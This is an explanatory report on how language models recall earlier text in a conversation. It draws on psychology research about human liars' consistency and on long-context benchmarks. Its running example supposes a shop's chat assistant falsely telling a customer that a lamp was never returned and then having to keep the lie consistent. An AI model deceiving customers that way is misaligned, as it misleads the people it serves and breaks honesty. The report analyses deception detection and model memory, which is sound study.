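# Where a language model's record of its own conversation fails as memory, and what that means for consistent lying

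## What does a language model use as memory of a conversation?

A large language model, such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. People hold conversations with these models that go on for dozens of exchanges, and businesses use them as agents, which carry out tasks by calling software tools such as a search engine or a file editor. In both uses, what the model writes has to be consistent with what it wrote earlier.

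Staying consistent gets harder when something the model wrote earlier was a lie. A human liar has to remember the invented story, and people slip. A language model may not have to remember it if it can reread the entire conversation word for word, but that depends on which text it has available when it writes. The engineering of the system largely determines this.

### Tokens and the context window

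Models process text in *tokens*. A token may be a whole word, part of a word, a single character or a punctuation mark. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives the rule of thumb that one token of English is about four characters, or three-quarters of a word. The count varies with the model and the language, and a capital letter or a leading space can change how a word splits.

The *context window* is the maximum number of tokens a model can process in one request. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares it to "working memory" and contrasts it with the much larger body of text the model learned from in training. Anthropic's current models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Haiku 5.5, have a window of one million tokens, or about 750,000 words; some older Claude models have 200,000 tokens. The limit covers the operator's standing instructions to the model (the *system prompt*),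 the messages on both sides, tool descriptions, tool results, images, and the reply the model is writing.

### Why the conversation goes back to the model every time

A language model stores what it learned in training in its *weights*, the numbers that control how strongly each unit in the network influences the others. Chatting with the model doesn't change them. *Teaching AI to learn*, published by the AI news outlet Transformer in January 2026, gives the example that telling a model it did a good job has no effect on its weights, which, for leading models, stay fixed after release.

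Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *LiveMem*, put the consequence in a formula. Leaving out their time subscripts, it reads

y ~ p_θ(y | C)

where y is the model's next output, θ stands for the weights and C for the text in the context window. The model draws its output from a probability distribution, and with θ fixed, only C can change that distribution. Two requests with the same C therefore have the same odds of every possible reply, whatever happened before either of them. Once a piece of text leaves the window, it can affect later replies only if some outside system puts it back, in full or in some condensed form.

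Researchers are working on models that can also store information outside the text of the conversation. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys methods that let a model update its weights, or some other internal state, while it is in use. Google's Titans design, as Transformer describes it, adds a small memory module to a fixed main model, and the module adjusts its own weights when it receives surprising input. Liu and colleagues added a fixed-size memory state to Qwen3-4B, a small open model, so that some information would survive after its text had left the window. On LongMemEval, a test with questions about long chat histories, their best version scored 0.302, compared with 0.224 for the unmodified model and 0.548 for a system that looked up passages of the old text. The added state evidently retained some useful information, but for these questions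 it worked much less well than looking up the text.

Engineers call a service *stateless* when it handles each request without keeping anything from the one before. OpenAI's guide to conversation state describes each request for text as "independent and stateless", and Anthropic, in *Using the Messages API*, tells developers to send the full conversation history with every request. (An API, or application programming interface, is the channel through which a developer's software reaches the model.)

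Suppose a shop runs a chat assistant whose system prompt includes the fact that eleven customers have returned a certain lamp as faulty. A customer first asks what the lamp costs. In the second turn, the customer asks whether anyone has ever returned one, and the model falsely answers that nobody has. In the third turn, the customer asks what usually goes wrong with the lamp.

| Turn | What the model receives | What the model writes |
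|---|---|---|
| 1 | System prompt; question about the price | The price |
| 2 | System prompt; question about the price; the price; question about returns | The false denial |
| 3 | System prompt; question about the price; the price; question about returns; the false denial; question about faults | An answer that has to fit the denial |

At turn *n* the model receives *n* messages from the user and *n* − 1 of its own replies, or 2*n* − 1 messages besides the system prompt. At turn 20 it receives 39. Over all 20 turns, it receives a total of 1 + 3 + 5 + … + 39 = 400 messages, counting repeats, although the user and the model have written only 40.

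OpenAI and Anthropic will both store the conversation for a developer who does not want to resend it. OpenAI keeps responses for 30 days by default and lets a new request point to an earlier one. It still bills all the earlier tokens as input, because the model still has to process them. Anthropic has a similar feature in beta, but a stored thread expires five minutes after its last request. These services change who holds the text between turns, but the model still depends on someone supplying it.

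A model's record of what it said is whatever text the sender puts where its replies go, whether or not the model wrote it. Anthropic tells developers that earlier replies in the history "don't have to come from Claude", and in its example the developer writes Claude's opening greeting.

Some products that appear to remember a user from one week to the next also do this by adding text to the model's context. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, keeps a file of notes from earlier sessions and loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes, whichever comes first, into the context of a new session. Hou and colleagues describe a broader move towards memory stores that sit outside the model and that the surrounding software reads and updates. The model usually receives only a selection or a set of notes from a separate conversation, but by default it receives everything from the current one. This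 report is about memory within a single conversation.

### Private reasoning, and who sees what

Before a visible reply, or between parts of one, many current models write *private reasoning* that the user never reads, in which they break a problem down and try out approaches. According to OpenAI's guide to reasoning models, this can take from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, depending on the problem. Models reason about easy questions too. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude Opus 5.5 uses 32 output tokens to pick the Latin word for "ant" from three options, though its visible reply is a single letter.

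The mechanism is easy to see in the gpt-oss models, which OpenAI released for others to run themselves, because a developer can assemble their input by hand. In OpenAI's example, a user asks for 2 + 2, and the model writes a private note that this is simple arithmetic, then the visible answer. When the user then asks about 9 / 2, the developer sends back the first question, the visible answer and the new question, but leaves out the private note. Several leading products, however, now return earlier reasoning to the model.

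A *turn* is one user message and everything the model does in reply, including any tool calls. Each call to the model within a turn is a *step*. If a user asks gpt-oss about the weather in San Francisco, in the first step the model writes a private note that it needs the weather tool, writes the tool call and stops. The developer's software runs the tool and sends everything back with the result added. OpenAI has developers include the private note at this point because the model is still partway through its reasoning. In the next step, the model writes its answer. Each step is as stateless as a new turn, so an agent that makes fifty tool calls one after another before answering processes its own record fifty-one times within a single turn.

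As a result, the same conversation exists in several versions. The *transcript* contains the messages and tool results word for word, but not the private reasoning. The *full log* is everything the developer or operator stores about a run, and it may include more than the model receives.

The user sees the least of the conversation's record. For example, in Anthropic's Claude Code, the system prompt loads before anything else and the user never sees it. Raw reasoning is usually hidden too. OpenAI provides a summary of it at most, and Anthropic leaves the reasoning field empty unless the developer asks for a summary. With gpt-oss, the developer can read the full reasoning, but OpenAI advises against showing it to users because it may contain harmful material or reveal rules from the developer's instructions, according to OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*.

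A model sometimes sees more of a conversation than the user does, and sometimes less than the operator does. Anthropic's *Context editing* explains that Anthropic's servers can edit a conversation before it reaches Claude, for example by clearing old tool results, while the developer's software keeps the unedited history. Similarly, when a conversation moves from Claude Fable 5.1 to Claude Opus 5.5, the API leaves out Fable 5.1's private reasoning because Opus 5.5 cannot read it. The developer's copy still contains that reasoning, and according to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, Fable 5.1 can read it again if the conversation moves back.

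A stored record is not always readable, though. OpenAI gives developers its models' reasoning in encrypted form, which they can store and send back but cannot read. Even so, an investigator with the full log may have material about a conversation that the model lacks when answering questions about that conversation.

### The case for a perfect memory

In the example of the shop's assistant again, the model's input at turn 20 contains the false denial from turn 2 exactly as the customer read it, along with the question that prompted it and every message since. Anthropic describes earlier turns in a standard conversation as "preserved completely". A chat of this length fits easily in the model's context window. At 500 words a message, 39 messages come to 19,500 words, or about 26,000 tokens, which is 2.6 percent of a million-token window.

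The model did not have to foresee in turn 2 that the subject would come up again, or rehearse its lie in between. The eleven returns are still in the system prompt, so it can also compare the false version with the true one before it replies. A human liar relying on recollection has no such text to consult. The claim that the transcript spares a model the work of remembering its lies seems roughly right for a conversation like this one.

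But the claim holds only for words that entered the transcript and stayed there, and only if the model makes good use of what is in its window. The transcript also doesn't mark lies as lies. The denial appears in the same form as the price of the lamp, and the contrary fact in the system prompt shows that it is false. If the only sign of the falsehood had been in the model's private reasoning, and that reasoning had not been included in later turns, rereading the transcript would recover the sentence but not why the model wrote it.

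The record can fail as memory in three ways:

1. The earlier text is still in the window but the model uses it poorly, because accuracy falls as the input grows (*long-context degradation*, or "context rot" in Anthropic's phrase).
2. The software replaces older parts of the conversation with a shorter summary or an encoded item to make room (*compaction*), and the exact wording drops out of the model's input.
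3. The private reasoning behind a reply never goes forward to the next turn, so the model has its own words without the reasoning that led to them.

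## What must a human liar remember from one interview to the next?

We can better judge how those gaps affect a language model that has lied if we know what lying demands of a person, who has no transcript to reread. Psychologists study this mostly through mock police interviews. In 2011, for example, Leins, Fisher and colleagues sent some pairs of volunteers to lunch together. They told other pairs to steal money from a purse in a nearby room and then claim they had been at lunch.

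A thief with this alibi has to keep track of four things:

1. What they have already said. If they told the first interviewer that they sat by the window, they should tell the second one the same.
2. What is true. The thief has to keep the real events in mind in order to avoid letting them slip.
3. What the listener knows or could find out. The alibi collapses if the interviewer has already learned that the restaurant was closed that day.
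4. Which new details fit all of this. If the interviewer asks who finished eating first, the answer has to agree with the story so far and with anything the interviewer can check, without giving away the theft.

Together these make up the liar's *consistency burden*, which is what a speaker must retain and check so that new statements fit earlier ones. *Outsmarting the Liars* (Vrij, Granhag and colleagues, 2011) describes the work of lying similarly. A liar has to invent a plausible story that fits whatever the interviewer knows or might discover, remember what they said and to whom, suppress the truth, and avoid giving the interviewer new leads. The paper also lists demands that have less to do with memory, such as controlling one's demeanour and watching the interviewer for signs of disbelief.

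A truthful diner has an easier job, because true details can't contradict one another or the restaurant's receipts. The diner only has to remember them correctly, though that still takes effort. In *Deception and Cognitive Load*, Sporer (2016) objected that many studies explain deception by mental effort alone, and proposed a model of how people produce truths as well as lies.

### Repeating and reconstructing

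Most people expect liars to contradict themselves. People most often cite inconsistency as their reason for disbelieving someone, according to *Does testimonial inconsistency indicate memory inaccuracy and deception?*, and lawyers often use it to attack witnesses in court.

*Communication with Forgetful Liars* (2018), a paper in economic theory, models this expectation formally. A sender knows a number *s* between 0 and 1 and sends a listener two messages about it, *m*₁ and *m*₂, far apart in time. The listener then chooses the action that matches her best estimate of *s*. If the sender told the truth the first time (*m*₁ = *s*), he remembers what he sent. If he lied (*m*₁ ≠ *s*), he forgets the message, though he still knows *s*. Two different messages cannot both equal *s*, so a mismatch proves that he lied at least once. To avoid a mismatch, a sender who lied the first time has to guess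 which lie he told.

In practice, truth-tellers forget too, and liars often know that an interview is coming and can rehearse for it. The model leaves out both facts because it assumes that truth-tellers remember perfectly and that liars forget.

The psychologists Pär Anders Granhag and Leif Strömwall built their *repeat versus reconstruct* hypothesis, first published in 1999, on those two facts. Liars know they need a good memory, so they settle on a story and try to repeat it. "Stick with the story" was one of the most common strategies that guilty participants reported in a 2007 experiment by Hartwig and colleagues. Innocent people prepare less, perhaps because they expect their innocence to be obvious. They reconstruct the event from memory each time they describe it, dropping some details and adding others. If the hypothesis is right, a liar's accounts should match each other at least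 as well as a truth-teller's.

Charles Brainerd and Valerie Reyna's fuzzy-trace theory helps to explain why honest accounts vary. As *External and internal influences yield similar memory effects* (2023) summarises it, people store two independent traces of an experience. A *verbatim* trace holds specific details, such as a bank robber's red jacket, and a *gist* trace holds the meaning, that someone robbed a bank. Verbatim traces fade faster, so people rely more on gist as time passes, which can lead to false memories.

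The theory suggests that someone who really ate at a restaurant may soon remember only the gist of the meal (a quick lunch, somewhere near the door) and fill in the rest a little differently each time they give their alibi. A liar with a short, rehearsed script has fewer details to forget. But the liar hasn't rehearsed answers made up on the spot, and a week later may remember only their gist.

### How often liars contradict themselves

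Granhag and Strömwall tested their hypothesis by staging a violent incident in front of participants and questioning each one three times over 11 days. Half told the truth, and the others lied to protect the attackers. When the researchers compared the three statements from half of each group, they found no direct contradictions. Liars and truth-tellers repeated and left out similar shares of details, though the liars added more new ones.

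Granhag, Strömwall and Jonsson (2003) then questioned ten pairs who had eaten lunch together and ten pairs who had only agreed to say they had, interviewing each person twice. They found three contradictions in total. Individual liars were as consistent over time as individual truth-tellers, but this time the truth-tellers added more new details. Members of a lying pair also agreed with each other more closely than members of a truthful pair. Wagenaar and Dalderop found the same in 1994 when they compared six pairs who had visited a zoo with six who had invented the visit.

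Changes in an honest account are often accurate, which makes them poor evidence of lying. Gilbert and Fisher had people recall an event twice, with different prompts each time. *The effect of credibility assessment techniques on consistency and subsequent memory* reports that, in their study, 95 percent of the details people gave both times were correct, as were 93 percent of those they dropped the second time and 87 percent of those they added. Outright contradictions were rare, and only 49 percent of the contradictory details were correct. CREST's *When Does (In)Consistency Matter?* warns interviewers that even a contradiction in one part of an account doesn't make the whole account false.

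Some experiments do support the popular view that liars are less consistent than truth-tellers. Walczyk and colleagues (2009) used an automated interview to ask people about their biographies and recent activities. The odds that an answer would be consistent were nearly seven times as high for truth-tellers as for liars. In a second experiment, rehearsal helped liars only a little. Truth-tellers' odds were ten times those of liars who had not rehearsed and eight times those of liars who had. Psychologists have generally found smaller differences when a person conducts the interview, perhaps because a liar can then tell a prepared story.

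*What does consistency reveal about credibility?* pools results from 52 studies with about 4,370 participants and treats four kinds of consistency separately. The table gives *g*, the difference between liars' and truth-tellers' averages in standard deviations. A positive *g* means that liars were less consistent. The last column uses the formula Φ(*g*/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, to convert *g* into the chance that a randomly chosen liar is less consistent than a randomly chosen truth-teller. This conversion assumes that both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width.

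| Kind of consistency | *g* | Chance that the liar is less consistent |
|---|---|---|
| Between details in one statement | 0.22 | 56% |
| Between one person's separate statements | 0.05 | 51% |
| Between different suspects' statements | 0.39 | 61% |
| Between a statement and other evidence | 1.38 | 84% |

For one person's separate statements, the result was close to chance. The data were about 9.7 times as likely if liars and truth-tellers do not differ as if they do, which is fairly strong evidence that there is no difference. The evidence for a difference within a single statement was weak and came mainly from rare contradictions. For different suspects' statements, the data were inconclusive.

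A contradiction could still be informative when one occurs. Researchers measure this with a *diagnostic value*. If inconsistent details make up 20 percent of liars' answers and 5 percent of truth-tellers', inconsistency has a diagnostic value of 4. In experiments published by 2014, the values for inconsistency reached 8.4, but every value of 4 or more came from interviews that were automated or deliberately made the liar's task harder. A properly conducted eyewitness identification has a value of about 15. Consistency was an even weaker sign of honesty, with values between 0.5 and 2, where 1 means no information.

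Most of these liars were students whom an experimenter had told to lie about a trivial offence. They had little to lose and may have had less to remember than a suspect who has to keep up a false story for months.

### Questions the liar did not prepare for

A prepared story covers only the questions the liar foresaw. Vrij, Leal and colleagues (2009), in *Outsmarting the Liars: The Benefit of Asking Unanticipated Questions*, exploited this with another restaurant alibi. Some pairs ate lunch together, other pairs pretended they had, and everyone had a chance to prepare. The interviewer questioned each person alone, starting with predictable questions such as what they did in the restaurant. The interviewer then asked about space and time, such as where the nearest diners sat and who finished eating first, and had each person draw the restaurant's layout.

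Comparing partners' answers to the predictable questions separated liars from truth-tellers no better than chance. Comparing their answers to the spatial questions correctly identified 80 percent of the liars and 60 percent of the truth-tellers. Comparing their drawings identified 75 percent of the liars and 80 percent of the truth-tellers, according to Bennett & Bennett (2009), a law firm's blog. The lying partners' answers could differ even if neither had forgotten anything, because they had never agreed on where the nearest diners sat and each had to invent an answer without knowing the other's.

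Aaron Ball pointed out in a comment on the blog that these rates look less impressive when liars are rare. If 100 of every 1,000 people lie, the spatial questions would catch 80 of them but also flag 360 of the 900 truth-tellers. About 82 percent of the people flagged would be innocent.

When a suspect has no partner whose account can be compared, an interviewer can ask the suspect the same unexpected question twice. Vrij and colleagues argued in 2011 that an invented answer may be less stable in memory than a real event, especially if the interviewer changes the format. For example, a liar who mentioned a table without saying where it stood has to choose a place for it when asked for a drawing.

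Leins, Fisher and Vrij (2012), in *Drawing on Liars' Lack of Cognitive Flexibility*, tested the effect of changing the format between interviews. Some participants carried out tasks in a room, such as turning on a radio and completing a puzzle, while others only claimed to have done them. Each person reported what was in the room twice, each time in words or in a drawing. Truth-tellers were more consistent overall, and their advantage was larger when the format changed. The researchers' explanation is that truth-tellers could rely on a rich memory of the room, while liars probably had only a general idea of the events they had made up.

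Interviewers can also make the repeat strategy harder. In *Strategic Interviewing to Detect Deception*, the researchers asked focused questions, pressed for quick answers, lengthened the gap between interviews and did not tell participants there would be a second. Under these conditions, liars were less consistent than truth-tellers and gave more evasive answers. The researchers had expected inconsistencies about minor details to be more revealing than those about central ones, but they were not, so the liars' trouble was not limited to forgetting minor details.

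It is less clear how well the method works outside these experiments. One meta-analysis covered interviews designed to make lying more demanding, many of which use unexpected questions. It put accuracy in detecting lies at 71 percent, against 56 percent for standard interviews. But it combined results from statistical classification with results from human judgement, as *Unanticipated questions can yield unanticipated outcomes in investigative interviews* explains. When Levine and colleagues separated the two, statistical classification reached 78 percent and human judgement only 62 percent. Unexpected questions may also be less effective at exposing lies about future plans. In *Detecting false intentions using unanticipated questions*, some participants planned to install a virus on a computer and others to install presentation software. Unexpected questions produced longer answers, but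 the liars' answers were no less plausible or detailed than the truth-tellers'.

### Evidence the liar does not know about

In the pooled results, the largest difference by far was between what liars said and what other evidence showed. To avoid contradicting that evidence, a liar has to guess what the interviewer already knows, and a perfect memory of earlier statements doesn't help with that.

The *strategic use of evidence* technique makes the guess harder. Suppose police have camera footage of a suspect's car on Sunday afternoon. Without mentioning it, they ask what the suspect did that afternoon, then whether anyone drove the car. An innocent driver will probably mention the trip, while a guilty one may well deny it and contradict the footage. In a 2006 experiment by Hartwig and colleagues, police trainees who had learned the technique judged 85 percent of suspects correctly, compared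 with 56 percent for trainees who had not.

Some interviewers reveal evidence in stages, from vague to specific ("in the neighbourhood", then "entering the house"). At each stage the suspect can either stick to the earlier story, which contradicts the evidence, or change the story to fit, which contradicts the earlier statement. Deeb's thesis *(In)Consistencies as Cues to Deception* similarly found that liars' countermeasures sometimes succeeded but reduced one or more kinds of consistency.

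### What lying does to the liar's memory

Lying can also damage the liar's memory of what really happened. Otgaar and Baker (2018), in *When lying changes memory for the truth*, reviewed the research and concluded that, depending on the type of lie, liars may forget details, remember things that were never there, or both.

Falsely denying something tends to cause forgetting. In a series of experiments, Otgaar and colleagues showed people a video or set of pictures and had some of them falsely deny details in an interview. In a later memory test, when they were told to answer honestly, the deniers were less likely to remember having discussed those details with the interviewer, which the researchers call *denial-induced forgetting*. This matters for consistency because someone who forgets that a subject came up may also forget having denied anything about it.

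*The impact of lying about a traumatic virtual reality experience* (2019) found that false denials impaired memory for both the scene and the interview. Details that participants had recalled in a memory test before lying seemed to be protected. Repetition may also matter. In a 2020 experiment, 121 people watched a film of an electrician committing a burglary, then lied or told the truth about details of it over the next ten days. Repeated denial weakened their memory of the film, but repeated lying did not, overall, weaken their memory of having discussed the details. In another study, participants did a mock shopping task, then answered questions about it honestly or deceptively. Denial-induced forgetting appeared only among people who were highly involved in the task, but liars had trouble remembering whom they had lied to at both levels of involvement.

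Vieira and Lane found that participants remembered their false descriptions of objects far more easily than their false denials (Medical Xpress, 2013). They showed people pictures of objects, had them describe or deny various objects, truthfully or falsely, and tested their memory two days later. Lane thinks inventing something leaves a stronger memory because it takes more mental work, since the liar has to keep many constraints in mind at once.

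However, inventing details can distort memory of the truth. In a 2004 study by Pickel, people who saw a robber on video and then made up a description had trouble remembering the real robber later, and they mixed their inventions with the facts. Chrobak and Zaragoza (2008) asked participants to describe entire events they had never witnessed, and over time half of them developed false memories of those events. Those participants were told to make something up, which may differ from choosing to deceive. Li notes in *Do liars come to believe their own lies?* that the few studies of how lying affects memory for the truth have used inconsistent methods and reached conflicting results.

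## How reliably does a model recall its own words in a long conversation?

A language model can reread an earlier denial that a human liar might forget, but it has to find it among everything else in its context window. This is easy in a chat of twenty turns, but a coding agent that works for hours may fill hundreds of thousands of tokens, enough for long-context degradation to matter.

### Why a model can miss text in its own window

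To choose each new token, a model has to draw information from the tokens before it. Almost all large language models do this with a calculation called *attention*. The model computes a list of numbers called a *query* for the place where it is writing, and two more lists, a *key* and a *value*, for each earlier token. The better a token's key matches the query, the higher that token's score *s*. The model then converts the scores into shares that add up to 1:

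share of token i = e^(s_i) / (e^(s_1) + e^(s_2) + … + e^(s_N))

Here N is the number of tokens. Finally, the model averages the values, weighting each token's value by its share, and passes the result to the next stage.

The attention shares add up to 1, so one token's share can grow only if others shrink. Suppose the shop's assistant is about to answer another question about the lamp, and one token in its earlier false denial scores 8 points above each of *n* other tokens, which all have the same score. That token's share is then e⁸ / (e⁸ + *n*), where e⁸ is about 2,981.

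| Competing tokens | The denial's share of attention |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 75% |
| 10,000 | 23% |
| 100,000 | 3% |

The denial matches the query equally well in every row, but in the last one 97 percent of the attention goes elsewhere.

Real models do much better than this. Irrelevant tokens don't all score alike, and training can widen the gap between their scores and those of relevant tokens. A small increase goes far, because each extra point multiplies a token's weight by about 2.7. If the number of competing tokens grows from 1,000 to 100,000, the denial's lead only has to rise from 8 points to about 12.6 to keep a 75 percent share. Models also run many attention calculations in parallel, called *heads*, in each of dozens of *layers*. One head can detect mentions of the lamp while another detects who is speaking, and later layers can combine the two.

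A small share may also be enough. If the values of the other tokens are equally large but point in unrelated directions, they mostly cancel out in the average. The denial's contribution is then about e⁸/√*n* times as large as all the others combined, which is still about 9 times when *n* is 100,000.

Similar passages are a bigger problem, because they don't cancel out. Suppose the customer has asked about returns for eight lamps and received eight answers. If the right answer scores 1 point above each of the other seven, its share is e / (e + 7), or 28 percent, even if the model ignores the rest of the conversation. The other 72 percent goes to plausible answers about the wrong lamps.

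Position can also matter because models process information about where each token is in the input. The same sentence may score differently near the beginning than near the end.

### Picking out one of several similar replies

A widely used test comes close to asking a model to recall its own words. *Multi-round co-reference resolution*, or MRCR, works like this:

1. The tester generates a long conversation in which a user asks for pieces of writing and an assistant supplies them.
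2. Several of the requests have the same form. In the example that LLM Stats' *OpenAI-MRCR* gives, they ask for poems about tapirs, and each reply is a different poem. Testers call these the *needles*, and the hardest common version has eight.
3. Other text fills the conversation to the length the tester wants, which may be a million tokens.
4. At the end, the tester asks the model to return, say, the second poem about tapirs.

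All eight poems match the topic, so the model has to tell them apart, work out their order and copy the right one. It didn't write the poems, but they appear where its own replies would, so recalling them is much the same task as recalling its own words.

The number of needles makes a large difference. In December 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored nearly 100 percent with four needles in conversations of up to 256,000 tokens, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game*. With eight needles, it scored 77.0 percent in conversations of 128,000 to 256,000 tokens. This drop fits the attention arithmetic if similar passages are the main difficulty.

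*Long Context Benchmarks* (2026), a survey from March, collected the eight-needle scores that developers had published by then. GPT-5.4, released that month, scored 97.3 percent on conversations of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, 86.0 percent at 64,000 to 128,000 and 79.3 percent at 128,000 to 256,000. Its accuracy fell much further in longer conversations. The scores in *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement for that model, show that the company's later models have made up most of the loss.

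| Model | 256,000–512,000 tokens | 512,000–1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 57.5% | 36.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.5% | 73.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100.0% | 96.3% |

OpenAI reports each model's best score at any level of reasoning effort, so a model may do worse at a lower level. Even so, this is a big improvement in less than a year. The programmer Simon Willison wrote that OpenAI may have overcome one of the field's persistent problems.

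In early 2026, scores for other developers' models differed widely at a million tokens. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76.0 percent in February. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, released the same month, scored only 26.3 percent, compared with 84.9 percent at 128,000 tokens. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* shows a similar drop for a later model, from 77.3 percent at 128,000 tokens to 26.6 percent at a million. Gemini 3.7 Flash later scored 97.0 percent at 128,000 tokens, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash*.

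These scores are only roughly comparable between companies. *Long Context Benchmarks* found three eight-needle scores for GPT-5.2 at about 256,000 tokens: 77.0, 70.0 and 63.9 percent. The testers used different reasoning settings and ways of averaging.

The differences hardly matter in conversations of ordinary length. At 16,000 to 32,000 tokens, a range that includes the twenty-turn chat with the shop's assistant, GPT-5.4 already scored 97.2 percent when it had to tell eight near-identical requests apart. Recall in that chat should have been easier, because the customer asked about returns only once.

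### Questions that don't point to the answer

An MRCR prompt specifies exactly what the model should look for. A customer who asks what usually goes wrong with the lamp doesn't mention returns or say that an earlier answer is relevant, so the model has to make that connection itself to stay consistent.

Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and several Qwen3 models, on tasks that stayed equally difficult while the input grew. Evidence against long inputs suits Chroma's business, because the company works on retrieval software, which finds relevant passages so that a model doesn't have to read everything. But Chroma published the code so that others could repeat the tests.

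In the first task, Chroma hid one sentence in a collection of essays or research papers and asked a question about it. The sentence had eight versions, some worded much like the question and others only loosely related to it. When the input was short, the better models could handle even the loosely related versions. As the input grew, accuracy fell for both kinds, but faster for the loosely related ones. Chroma also cites an example from an earlier test, NoLiMa, which asks which character has been to Helsinki. The answer depends on a sentence about Yuki living next to the Kiasma museum, so a model that searches for "Helsinki" finds nothing.

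The researchers then added distractors. The correct sentence said that a college classmate's best writing tip was to write every week. One distractor gave a college professor's tip to write every day, and another gave a classmate's tip from high school. A single distractor lowered accuracy and four lowered it further, and the effects were larger in longer inputs. Claude models, especially Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, often wrote that they could not find an answer, while GPT models more often gave a confident wrong one. If a model is maintaining a lie, saying that it cannot find an answer may seem evasive, but a confident wrong answer can produce an outright contradiction.

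The sentence's position made no notable difference in this task, but all 18 models did better when the researchers shuffled the sentences of the surrounding essays and papers into random order. A misplaced sentence may stand out less in a coherent text, though one would expect the opposite, and Chroma could not explain the result. It also didn't establish why accuracy falls with length. Competition for attention is a likely explanation, but these experiments did not test it directly.

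Another experiment used chat histories from LongMemEval, the test Liu and colleagues used to evaluate their added memory. Models answered 306 questions using either the full history, averaging about 113,000 tokens, or only the relevant parts, averaging about 300. Every model did better with the short version. Letting models reason before answering helped with both versions but did not close the gap.

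One of the questions was how many days had passed between the user attending a gardening workshop and planting tomato saplings. The full history contained both dates, and the correct answer was six days. Claude Sonnet 4, running without reasoning, replied that the history did not give the dates.

Models also made mistakes when they only had to copy. Chroma gave them a word repeated between 25 and 10,000 times, with one different word somewhere in the sequence (such as "apples" among many repetitions of "apple"), and told them to reproduce the text exactly. Every model became less accurate as the sequence got longer. This time position did matter, and models placed the odd word correctly most often when it came near the beginning. Some kept repeating the common word until they reached their output limit. In one attempt at 5,000 words, Qwen3-8B stopped copying and wrote several times that it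 needed a break and might go to the beach.

All of these models date from July 2025 or earlier, and MRCR scores have risen so much since then that today's best models would probably show smaller losses than Chroma measured. But high MRCR scores don't show whether the newest models still have trouble when a question only loosely matches the text that answers it.

### Noticing what isn't there

A model that adds to a false story also has to know what it has *not* said. If the customer claims that the assistant promised a free replacement, the model has to establish that it didn't. Before inventing a sales figure for the lamp, it has to check that it hasn't already given one.

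AbsenceBench (Fu et al., 2025) tests whether models can tell that text is missing. According to Chroma, models become less accurate at this task too as the input grows, even though it looks about as easy as finding a sentence. The task may be difficult because attention works by matching queries to the keys of text in the window. A missing sentence has no keys, so the model has to infer the gap from the text around it.

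A failed search is also hard to distinguish from a correct finding that nothing is there. Claude Sonnet 4's answer about the gardening workshop would have been right if the user had never given the dates. Similarly, a model that overlooks its earlier sales figure can invent a second one without any sign of an error. The free replacement case is safer because the customer's claim at least gives the model something specific to look for.

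### Finding a statement and using it

Even a model that finds the right passages may not combine them correctly. GraphWalks, another long-context test, gives the model a long list of links between points, which are labelled with random-looking strings of characters. The model must trace the links outwards from one point, step by step, so it has to use many scattered facts in the right order.

GPT-6 Astra, which was almost perfect on MRCR, scored 71.8 percent on GraphWalks, a network-tracing task, compared with 96.2 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, according to Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Carbon is now available, but only for top-tier subscribers*. Gemini 4 Neon scored 95.2 percent on inputs of 256,000 to a million tokens, according to NDTV Profit's *Google Rolls Out Gemini 4 Neon With One Million-Token Context Window*. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 scored 91.1 out of 100 on the tracing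 task at 256,000 tokens and 79.4 at a million, according to Agentpedia, a website about AI tools. The longer input also contains a larger network to trace, so length alone doesn't explain the drop.

Keeping a story consistent over many turns is probably more like GraphWalks than like copying out a poem, because the model may have made a dozen earlier statements, several of which limit what it can say now.

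The same difficulty appears in much shorter conversations. In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026), Laban and colleagues took tasks that a model can solve from a single message and revealed them a piece at a time. One task is to work out how much more three loaves of bread cost than two bagels, when bread is $2 a loaf and bagels are $1 each. The first message gives the goal, and later messages give the remaining details. The model replies after every message, but only its final answer counts.

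Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, extended this test to users who change their minds or consider doing so. They ran eight models on several versions of each of 414 tasks from Laban and colleagues, covering mathematics, programming, database queries and software tool calls. In their example, a user is working out the cost of four bags and then suggests buying two. The right answer drops from $300 to $150 if the user settles on two, but stays at $300 if the user decides against the change.

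| How the user presents the task | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|
| All in one message | 91.7% |
| Spread over several turns | 55.4% |
| Spread out, with two added clarifications that change nothing | 51.0% |
| Spread out, with a proposed change that the user accepts | 49.9% |
| Spread out, with a proposed change that the user rejects | 47.4% |

Performance fell by 36.3 percentage points when the task was spread over several turns, even though the models had all the same information by the end. These conversations are far too short for competition among 100,000 tokens to explain the loss. Laban and colleagues attributed the drop they found mainly to models guessing at details the user had not yet given and attempting a full solution too early.

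The loss depended heavily on the task. Several recent models lost little accuracy when writing code but more than half when writing database queries.

| Model | Code, one message | Code, several turns | Database, one message | Database, several turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96% | 93% | 94% | 43% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 98% | 95% | 93% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 97% | 88% | 94% | 42% |
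| Llama 3.1 8B | 45% | 25% | 79% | 22% |

Chen and colleagues suggest that developers' recent work on coding agents may have made models more robust in long conversations about code. But this robustness is uneven, since Claude Sonnet 5's accuracy on code dropped from 88 to 58 percent when the user added two clarifications that changed nothing.

The rejected changes are the most relevant to lying. Sometimes a model succeeded in the plain multi-turn version but failed when the user proposed a change and then rejected it. In 60 percent of these failures, the rejected detail appeared in the final answer. Accuracy fell further with repetition. After four rejected proposals, four models averaged 20.8 points below their accuracy in the plain version, compared with 8.1 points below after four rounds of harmless clarification. The researchers think models confuse what someone has mentioned with what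 is still in effect.

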